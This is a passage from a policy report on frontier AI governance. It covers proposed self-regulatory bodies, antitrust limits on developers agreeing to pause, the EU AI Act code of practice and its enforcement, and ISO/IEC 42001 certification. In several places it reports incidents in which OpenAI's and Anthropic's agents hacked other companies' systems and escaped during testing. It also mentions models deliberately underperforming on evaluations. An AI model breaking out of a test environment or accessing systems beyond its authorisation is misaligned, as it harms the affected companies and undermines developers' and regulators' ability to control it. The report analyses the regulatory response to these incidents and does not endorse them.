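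Other parts of the Council on Foreign Relations plan would be useful whichever structure wins:

- Agreements would tie several years of funding to guaranteed access, including access to models that companies use only internally, so that a company could not quietly drop either.
- From the first day, the body would sort its findings into public ratings, confidential reports for the developer and classified details.
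- Scholarships, stable careers and conflict-of-interest rules would make testing a profession instead of a step towards a job at an AI company.
- Allied governments and public interest groups would have reserved seats.

Public ratings would be a clear improvement on INPO's scores, which are shared only within the industry. Nguyen and colleagues' advice on certificates is more debatable. Because models change so quickly, they would certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a particular model's test results. The chemical industry also certified its members' management practices, and economists found no discernible effect on pollution. Continuous monitoring could avoid that outcome if it tracked what models do. But if auditors checked only that a monitoring procedure existed, a developer could pass while its models behaved badly.

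### Whether private rules would protect the incumbents

Graham Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…*, draws on the history of financial regulation to argue that self-regulatory bodies may play a narrow role in AI regulation but can never replace public oversight. He also warns against locking in arrangements that benefit a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. Steele, a senior Treasury official under President Biden, wrote the article for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank.

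Hassabis's proposal could harm the leading companies' competitors. If those companies influence the thresholds and the tests, they may choose requirements that they already meet and that a newcomer would find expensive. A 30-day review is also a greater burden on a company with one product than on a company with dozens. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, wrote in September that the argument was about who writes the rules and whose interests they protect, and accused the big American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Cohere competes with those companies, and both sides have an obvious interest in the outcome.

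Other critics doubt that the companies would regulate themselves strictly enough. Fortune quotes Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, calling self-regulation "not viable". Bill Gates also said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, Stan reports. A body could set rules that are too weak to protect the public but expensive enough to keep newcomers out.

Thomas gives the best reply to these objections. Independent members would outnumber industry members on the board by two or three. Developers would elect the industry members jointly, so that no company owned a seat. A new independent member would need majority support from both groups. The board could punish developers, and the supervisor could punish them if the board failed to. Developers would also want the rules enforced against their rivals, since each rule burdens some companies more than others.

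Supporters also doubt that an ordinary agency could do the job. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year. At that price, the government testing centre's entire budget would pay for ten. Congress could in theory let an agency pay such salaries and skip the usual rule-making delays, but Thomas observes that it has never done so, though it has repeatedly given self-regulatory bodies that freedom. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) also argues that AI moves too fast for conventional federal rule-making.

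Thomas adds that the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so any federal AI regulator would follow the party in power. A private board would be harder for the White House to control. This is an advantage, but it is also a reason for Steele's concern, because voters couldn't remove the board as they can a president.

Steele and Thomas reach different conclusions, but both want the government to hold authority over the private body. Thomas's defence depends entirely on a supervisor that can veto rules, hear appeals and act when the body does not. The plan that The Information described includes none of those protections, so the case for a federally supervised regulator is a poor argument for the Standards Authority as its founders reportedly intend to launch it. Public opinion may push the founders towards the supervised version, since 80 per cent of American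 adults, according to a figure Lawfare cited in April, think the government should regulate AI safety even if progress slows.

Thomas suggests a way to move in that direction before Congress acts. The president could use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government organise industry for national defence, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers. The government's testing centre would approve the resulting guidelines, and federal agencies would buy AI only from companies that followed them. The loss of government contracts would be the body's first real penalty. The agreement would also shield the companies from antitrust law, which could otherwise stop three competitors from agreeing to slow down together. *Governing AI Without Agencies* identifies antitrust law as the central limit on private AI governance.

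## What antitrust law lets rival developers agree on

Developers that fear a race could agree to test more or to slow down together, but agreements between competitors can violate antitrust law even when their motive is safety. Developers can warn each other about a dangerous capability at little legal risk, but agreeing to postpone their next training runs would carry a large risk. In 2026, some in the industry began asking for legal protection to coordinate a slowdown.

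### The calls to slow down

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face and a second company, Modal Labs, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted to be able to slow down if it ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). In a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI supported developing such tools. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said developers might have to pace AI so that society had time to adapt (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*,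 2026).

Anthropic's chief executive went further on 12 September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that researchers can now learn much about dangerous behaviour from AI models, so an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk (Amodei, 2026). He argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them.

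Amodei proposed three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do even if its rivals did not. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He acknowledged that some coordination between companies would be "legally challenging" and would need government support.

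Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. He agrees that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but questions whether the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that keeps every company in its current position benefits the leader most.

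### What section 1 forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Almost any contract restrains somebody, so courts do not apply the words literally. They condemn a few kinds of agreement between competitors outright, or *per se*, including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Once a plaintiff proves such an agreement, the companies cannot defend it by pointing to its benefits.

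Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. If two developers built a test for biological risks together, a court would ask whether the project had raised prices or shut out a rival, and whether it had led to better products. If they instead agreed on a minimum price for their safest models, the court would find the agreement illegal without asking whether the extra revenue paid for safety research.

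Section 1 applies only to agreements. A developer that decides alone to pause does not violate it, even if it is responding to public pressure.

The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general, customers and competitors can all enforce antitrust law. Private plaintiffs can usually recover three times their losses, so companies whose illegal agreement cost customers $200 million could owe them $600 million.

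### Safety in the Supreme Court

Three Supreme Court cases show how a good cause can fail as a defence, and how a standards body can get into trouble.

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that engineers competing on price would do worse work and endanger the public. The Court called this argument a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act's basic policy. Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so the engineers could not argue that competition itself was too dangerous for their profession.

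Under this ruling, AI developers could defend a common test in court by arguing that it helps buyers compare models, which benefits competition. They would find it harder to rely on the main reason for the test, which is to protect people who never bought a model. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that a court might be more lenient because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls on outsiders, but developers could not count on that.

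*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a safety code for boilers. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for devices that shut off a boiler's fuel when its water runs low. One of its executives, who was vice-chairman of the society's subcommittee on that part of the code, helped write a letter asking the society about a feature of a rival's device. The subcommittee's chairman drafted a reply suggesting that such a device was unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's sales staff showed the reply to customers. The Court held the society liable because the two volunteers had appeared to act with the society's authority, even though the society had not approved the scheme or gained from it.

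Six years later, *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* concerned a vote on whether a private association's electrical code should allow plastic tubing for wires. Makers of steel tubing recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the plastic, which lost by four votes. This did not break the association's rules. Many states and cities copied the code into law, so Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of the steel tubing, argued that it was in effect lobbying government, which antitrust law permits. The Court rejected this defence.

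The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could face both problems. If an employee of one founder, serving on an Authority committee, interpreted a test so that a competitor's open-weight model failed, the competitor could sue the Authority as well as the founder. Balanced committees, published reasons and a right of appeal would therefore protect the Authority as well as the companies it judged.

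### Four agreements, from safest to riskiest

Sharing information about dangerous capabilities is the safest of the four, and members of the Frontier Model Forum have already agreed to do it. A warning about a jailbreak, for example, contains no information about prices. The risk grows if a warning includes when an unreleased model will go on sale or what it will do, because competitors that know each other's plans can compete less hard without agreeing to. Developers can reduce this risk by removing release dates and commercial details, or by sending warnings through an intermediary.

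Uncertainty about antitrust law can limit even lawful cooperation. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, but only on models already available to the public. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) says fear of regulators may have been the reason.

A common test is also fairly safe legally if each developer can still decide for itself what to do with the results. Courts usually apply the rule of reason to standards, which can help buyers compare products and save small companies from inventing their own tests. The danger is that the largest developers might design a test that only they can afford, or that open-weight models cannot pass for reasons unrelated to safety.

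The antitrust risk rises sharply if developers also agree not to release models that fail the test, because a court could see a promise to keep products off the market as a limit on output. Their best argument would be that each company withholds only its own unsafe products and competes freely with its other products. Published criteria and an independent tester would strengthen that argument, because competitors could not use the test to delay a model they feared.

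Courts have sometimes allowed competitors to limit output where they must cooperate to have a product at all. Sports teams, for example, have to agree on the rules of the game. But AI developers can sell models without each other's help, so the comparison with sports teams is weak.

An agreement to delay training carries the most antitrust risk, because it would hold back models that nobody has shown to be unsafe. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) analyses a scheme from the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models. They all resume work once the danger has been investigated and the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

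If the developers signed a contract to pause together, a court might condemn it outright. Each could instead sign a separate contract with the same auditor. Felstead considers this easier to defend, but one company's failure would still stop its competitors from working. The legal problem is hard to avoid because the clear terms, inspections and penalties that a pause needs to be effective are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement. In the two-developer game, for example, the penalty makes both developers test.

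In its charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious competitor that comes close to building AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI could lawfully decide on its own to stop competing, but assisting the competitor would probably require an agreement, which Felstead thinks could violate section 1.

### Protection under existing law

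Developers can describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. A favourable letter would help developers who want to adopt a common test, but private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue, and a later administration could take a different view.

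In December 2024 the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, voted against the withdrawal. By June 2026 the agencies had opened a public inquiry into new guidelines, and several submissions asked for protection for AI safety work. The old guidelines might not have helped the leading developers much, since their general "safety zone" covered only collaborations whose participants together held no more than 20 per cent of the market.

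A 2004 statute extended an earlier law on joint research to give standards bodies some protection. Courts must judge a qualifying body's standards work under the rule of reason. If the body notifies the agencies in advance, successful plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses, not three times as much. To qualify, the body needs open procedures, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and decisions by consensus. The Standards Authority has not announced any of these features. The statute protects only the body itself, so Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could still face triple damages for their conduct there.

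The earlier law gives similar protection to companies that sign a contract for joint research, which could include developing a test together. It excludes agreements that restrict the sale of products, so it probably would not cover a pause. Felstead suggests amending the law to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and are open to review.

Government-directed cooperation offers stronger protection. Under the Defense Production Act, companies that follow an approved voluntary agreement can use it as a defence in an antitrust case. The attorney general must first find that a less anticompetitive arrangement would not achieve the same purpose. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not defend price-fixing by showing that officials had tacitly approved it, so a promise to the White House to slow down together would not protect AI developers from a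 lawsuit.

Developers that paused because a statute required it would not be conspiring. By November 2026, Amodei was proposing legislation that included "speed limits" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Such a law would also bind a developer that refused to join a voluntary agreement.

### Whether Congress should grant an exemption

An exemption would instead let developers reach certain agreements without fear of antitrust claims. Congress created one in 2015 for companies that exchange information about cyber threats. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar bill for AI that would let companies exchange "information or assistance" to prevent or reduce the risks of frontier models. The agencies could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. The wording clearly covers warnings about dangerous capabilities, but it is less clear that a joint pause would count as assistance.

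Senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. The companies later approached Congress and federal regulators about a broader exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration called the bid "moat-digging".

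Ferguson had already raised similar doubts on 15 September, three days after Amodei's essay appeared. Speaking for himself and not naming Anthropic, he said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought they were seeking barriers to new competitors (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). This is a serious objection to a broad exemption, which could let the leading developers agree on how fast everyone should develop AI. It is much weaker against an exemption for sharing safety warnings, which would not keep anyone out of the market.

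Others think developers can cooperate under existing law. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides "real leadership". In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, antitrust lawyer Evan Miller also argues that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

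For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts in November how the law should treat an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption, and the most common answer was that guidance from the agencies would help. One contributor recalled that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred direct regulation, saying the major developers had shown they lacked the right incentives.

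The contributors disagreed more about whether the rule of reason was enough. One trusted it to handle legitimate cooperation. Another objected that it would invite agencies and courts to weigh competition against safety, which the *Professional Engineers* ruling arguably forbids and the agencies are not qualified to do. That contributor wanted agency guidance because it is easier to change than a statute.

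Opponents of an exemption have the better case on warnings and common tests, because review letters and clearer guidance would probably be enough for those. But the antitrust obstacle to a joint pause remains. An exemption could remove it, but the companies would still decide when to pause and for how long, and no rival would have to take part. A law requiring the pause would solve both problems, although Congress would have to define the danger that triggers it.

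### How European law differs

European competition law also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but companies can offer a defence for any type of agreement. Under Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, they can defend even a serious restriction if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition. A joint pause would have difficulty meeting these conditions, but the developers could argue that it did.

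Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a common standard normally raises no antitrust problem if anyone can take part in writing it, the process is transparent, everyone can use it on fair terms and nobody has to comply. A shared safety test could meet those conditions, but a binding promise not to release models that failed it would not.

In 2021 the Commission also fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. AI developers would also risk being fined if they agreed not to do more than a common safety test required.

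## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

Developers need no antitrust exemption to follow a law that applies to all of them, because obeying the same law is not collusion. The European Union has had such a law for frontier models, the AI Act, since 2024. The Act states the duties in a few broad sentences. A code of practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, describes in detail how a company can meet them. Independent experts wrote the code after long consultation with the companies it covers. The code is the main working example of co-regulation for frontier AI.

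### What the Act requires

The Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The Commission's guidelines define such a model as one that took more than 10²³ computing operations to train and can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The model's provider must document it for regulators and for businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they pose a systemic risk.

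A systemic risk is a risk of large-scale harm that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model poses one if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, though it can argue that its model is an exception. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure.

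The experts who wrote the code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these extra duties. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years, most of them well behind the frontier. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold or consider capabilities as well as compute.

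### What a signature is worth

Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must comply with the Act whether or not they sign. Signatories can show that they comply by following the code, and the Commission has promised to focus its enforcement on whether they follow it. Under the code's own text, however, adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). The Act reserves the legal presumption of conformity for companies that follow harmonised European standards, so *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) overstates the code's effect when it describes it as a presumption of conformity.

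A company that doesn't sign must prove its compliance some other way. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that the company compare its own measures with the code and explain the gaps, and warns that the company may receive more requests for information. The code is therefore a benchmark even for companies that reject it. Signing also helps a company facing a fine, because the Commission must take its commitments under the code into account when setting the amount.

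### One model, from framework to incident report

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter is limited to models with systemic risk.

The company first writes a safety framework, much like the ones Anthropic and OpenAI already had. The framework must define risk tiers, describe the safeguards each tier would require, and estimate when the company's models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far. The company must finalize the framework at least two weeks before release and, within five working days, give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules. It can revise the framework but must log what it changed and why. At least once a year, it must check whether it has followed the framework and record any lapses.

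**Risk identification.** Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks, including those to public health and fundamental rights, and write scenarios of how each risk might cause harm.

**Evaluation.** During development, the company runs quick tests at points set in advance, such as particular levels of training compute. Before release, it does a full assessment. Testers must try as hard as a determined attacker would to bring out the model's real abilities, and must guard against the model deliberately underperforming. The company also gathers evidence from outside the model, such as past incidents, and estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be.

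**Acceptance of risk.** The company compares the assessment results with its risk tiers, leaving a safety margin, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead. This requirement is stricter than anything in the White House accord, but the company defines what counts as acceptable risk.

**Mitigation.** *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) lists the code's examples of safeguards, including filtering training data, monitoring what users ask, training the model to refuse certain requests, and giving vetted users access first. The company also states which attackers it intends to withstand, including its own staff, and protects the model's weights against them.

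The company sends the AI Office a model report explaining why it considers the model safe enough to release. The report is due by the day of release, or up to 15 working days later if the company has sent an interim version. The company does not need the Office's approval to release the model.

**External assessment.** Independent evaluators must also test the model. The company can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. An open call lasting 20 working days counts as a search. Nguyen and colleagues observed that few people have the necessary skills, so companies could end up using the second exception routinely.

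**Incident reporting.** The code sets deadlines that run from the day the company learns that its model was involved.

| Serious incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

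An incident in which an AI agent hacked another company would probably belong in the second row. Officials in California concluded that the same kind of incident did not have to be reported.

### Four versions and a thousand participants

The Commission appointed thirteen independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, nine of whom were responsible for the safety chapter. The chapter's chairs were Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher in Vienna; Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI; and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. More than 1,000 stakeholders contributed, including developers, small businesses, academics, copyright holders and campaign groups, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and finished about ten weeks after the 2 May deadline.

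Comparing the drafts with the final text gives some idea of who got what.

| Issue | Earlier drafts | Final text | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance indicators | Included in the second draft, gone from the third | None | Industry |
| Large-scale discrimination | Compulsory to assess at first, optional in the third draft | Companies must consider fundamental rights, but discrimination is not one of the four compulsory risks | Civil society regained part of what it had lost |
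| Outside evaluation | Compulsory, with exceptions, in the third draft | Much the same | Civil society kept it |
| Whistleblowers | A separate commitment not to retaliate | Part of a measure on "healthy risk culture" | Industry |

The performance indicators would have given outsiders something specific to check. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says the experts strengthened the reporting commitments instead. The stronger commitments were a real gain, but most of the reports go to the AI Office, and companies need to publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce the risk. The experts considered existing legal protection for whistleblowers inadequate and asked the AI Office to set up a dedicated reporting channel, which it has since done.

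The requirement for outside evaluation is the best evidence that the companies did not get everything they wanted. Google criticised it in early 2025, but it stayed in the code. The drafters also partly restored fundamental rights to the text after civil society groups protested loudly over the third draft. The drafts do not record whose comments led to which change, so any one group's influence is partly guesswork.

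Participants also had unequal access. In April 2025 two campaign organisations, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that developers had been invited to their own workshops with the chairs, while other participants had to vote on one another's questions online. The Commission had a practical reason for the workshops, since only the developers knew how they tested their models. But the workshops also gave the companies with the most to lose the best opportunity to argue about details.

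Wide participation seems to have changed particular clauses more than the basic design. The plan from the start was for companies to write their own frameworks, and a thousand participants did not change that. Who wrote the text probably mattered more. Experts who did not work for a developer wrote the EU code, which sets deadlines for reporting incidents and names risks that companies must assess. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly drafted the White House accord, which his own company signed and which includes neither requirement.

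### Who signed

The European Commission announced 26 signatories on 1 August 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The Commission's current list, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, has 21 companies that signed all three chapters. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and many smaller European firms that are unlikely ever to train a model with systemic risk. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list.

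Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The code does go into more detail than the Act, which has no provisions on risk tiers or 20-day searches for an evaluator. But Meta still has to meet the Act's duties, and without the code it has less certainty about what will satisfy the AI Office.

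xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The company said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the code were harmful to innovation, and it called the copyright rules "over-reach". It must therefore demonstrate by other means that it complies with the Act on transparency and copyright.

Because the AI Act is binding, Meta's refusal to sign the code mainly changed how the company has to show that it complies. Under a purely voluntary scheme, refusing would have released it from the rules.

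### The AI Office begins to enforce

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. (The EU has postponed its separate rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 and August 2028.)

The AI Office can now demand documents, test models itself, order a company to reduce a risk and, if necessary, have a model withdrawn from the European market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, compared with $1 million for one violation in California.

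On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office had been "very cooperative" before then. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Office wanted to know how the most advanced developers protected their models from theft, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored use after release. The Office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that ignores such a request can receive a second one, and then a fine.

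The hacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents soon became the main test. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only requested information and was still assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

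The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and both companies' agents escaped during tests, so some lawyers think it doesn't cover the hacks. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The code supports that reading, since its signatories promise to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But the code is voluntary, and a fine would have to be based on the Act. If the exemption applies, the EU has much the same gap as California before release, when the best-known incidents happened.

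Staffing is another limit. In July the AI Office had 145 staff, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The experts behind the safety chapter had recommended 100 in the safety team and 200 overall. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, argued that the Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

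American pressure could also make the Commission hesitate. When it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price".

### Whether the code changed what developers do

Much of the safety chapter would have been familiar to the leading developers. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, equates the required framework with the policies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. CSET nonetheless judges that the chapter as a whole goes "far beyond current industry practices". Both can be right, because the code combined practices that various companies had tried, and each signatory was expected to adopt all of them.

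There are some signs that companies adjusted to the code. xAI issued its risk management framework on 20 August 2025, about three weeks after it signed, and Google DeepMind published a new version of its own framework on 22 September, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). Google's new version added harmful manipulation, one of the code's four compulsory risks. OpenAI also covers this risk in the document it wrote for regulators. The timing suggests that the code influenced xAI and Google, but xAI had published a draft before the code was final, and Google may have been planning the change anyway.

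Signing the code doesn't appear to separate careful companies from careless ones. In the July 2026 AI Safety Index, Meta, which had refused to sign, got a better grade for its safety framework than the signatories Mistral and xAI. The reviewers may not have seen everything the companies sent to the AI Office, which had no power to punish anyone yet. Even so, a year of voluntary adherence had not brought the weakest signatories up to the level of the strongest.

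The most noticeable change is that developers must now explain themselves to an authority that can fine them, though what it can check is still limited. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the Office is enforcing definitions that the companies partly set themselves, including what counts as safe and when a developer has tested enough. She proposes a public list of such choices, which companies would have to disclose but could still make themselves. In an open letter, several civil society groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, asked the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about compute and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what the companies declare.

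The Office has the legal means to do this. A regulation in force since 10 August 2026 sets out how companies must give the Office access to their models and how it can appoint independent experts to test them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. By early December the Commission had not announced any test of its own under these powers.

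## Technical standards bodies and the certificates they support

A company that meets a harmonised European standard is legally presumed to comply with the AI Act, once the Commission has reviewed the standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal. The code of practice doesn't carry this presumption. Private committees write harmonised standards, much as they wrote the standard Anthropic is certified to, and their procedures were designed for products that change slowly.

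### From proposal to publication

ISO's members are national standards bodies, one per country. They send experts to its technical committees and vote on drafts. The table, based on a chart that Standards Norway uses in its training courses, shows the default route.

| Stage | What happens | Default voting time |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Countries decide whether the world needs the standard | 12 weeks |
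| Preparation | A working group of experts writes a draft | No vote |
| Committee draft | Countries on the committee comment and seek consensus | 8 weeks, can be skipped |
| Enquiry | All national bodies comment and vote | 12 weeks, after 8 for translation |
| Final approval | Countries vote yes or no | Usually skipped, otherwise 8 weeks |
| Publication | ISO issues the standard | No vote |

A proposal needs a simple majority of the committee's participating members, and ISO also requires at least five of them to support it actively and nominate experts. In later votes, two-thirds of the participating members must vote yes, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be negative, according to an older ISO planning guide. If 30 countries vote and 9 of them object, the draft fails despite 70 per cent support.

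The default route takes up to 36 months, and the first 24 usually pass before the enquiry stage begins. A proposal submitted with a finished text can go straight to enquiry and become a standard in as little as nine months.

Frontier models arrive much faster than standards. Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024 and Claude 4 fourteen months later, with two substantial upgrades in between. By November 2026, Claude had reached version 5.2. If a committee had proposed a standard on the day Claude 3 came out, the standard would have been due in March 2027 under the default schedule.

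This delay gives committees a reason to standardise procedures rather than specific tests. A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may be too easy by the time members have voted on it, but a rule that developers must choose suitable tests and record the results will still make sense.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 asks of a developer

ISO/IEC 42001 is about procedures. Oracle, which holds a certificate, notes that the standard takes much of its structure from ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard. Both require an organisation to plan, act on the plan, check the results and correct what went wrong.

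Suppose a developer worries that its next model could help someone make a pathogen. Under ISO/IEC 42001 it would adopt a policy, make someone responsible, assess the risk, choose safeguards and check whether they work. It would also write a "statement of applicability" that records which of the 38 possible controls in an annex apply and justifies leaving out the rest. The standard does not specify which biological test to run or what score should stop a release. Google Cloud says on its certification page that the standard does not mandate specific AI controls.

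In *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, Vaidya (2026) describes the two stages of a certifier's first audit. Auditors first judge whether the company is ready. They then compare its statement of applicability with what it does, using its internal audit reports, its assessments of how AI systems affect people, and its register of models. In follow-up audits, they always review the company's own checks and corrections, and they pay special attention to AI systems it has added since. An AI incident can prompt an extra audit.

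ISO/IEC 42006 adds AI-specific requirements to the general international standard for bodies that certify management systems, including what auditors must know about AI and how much time an audit needs. This should stop a certifier from sending an information security auditor who has never examined an AI system. But people who understand both AI and auditing are scarce, as Vaidya points out.

Amazon's cloud business AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank that calls the standard AI's first global trust mark. The certificates cover different things, so a buyer has to check the scope of each one as well as who holds it. Google's covers its cloud platform, its Workspace office software and the Gemini app. IBM's covers the management system for its open Granite language models, according to Gauthier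 and Leist's *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*. OpenAI's covers consumer and business products and models, according to Bright Defense's *ISO 42001 Moves From AI Standard To Vendor Requirement*.

CEPA adds that the certificate does not guarantee that Anthropic's Claude is safe from misuse or that ChatGPT's answers will be accurate. Anthropic had held its certificate for well over a year when it reported that its agents had hacked into other companies' systems.

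The European Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for meeting the AI Act's rules on quality management, partly because the two texts define "risk" differently. In the ISO standard, risk means risk to the organisation, whereas the Act is concerned with risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the ISO definition, a company could weigh harm to the public against its own commercial opportunities. The standard also requires companies to assess how their systems affect people and society, which narrows the gap, but it lets each company decide how much those effects should matter.

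### Whether certified firms behave differently

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for good studies of its effects, but economists and management researchers have studied ISO 9001 for quality and ISO 14001 for environmental management, two older standards of the same kind.

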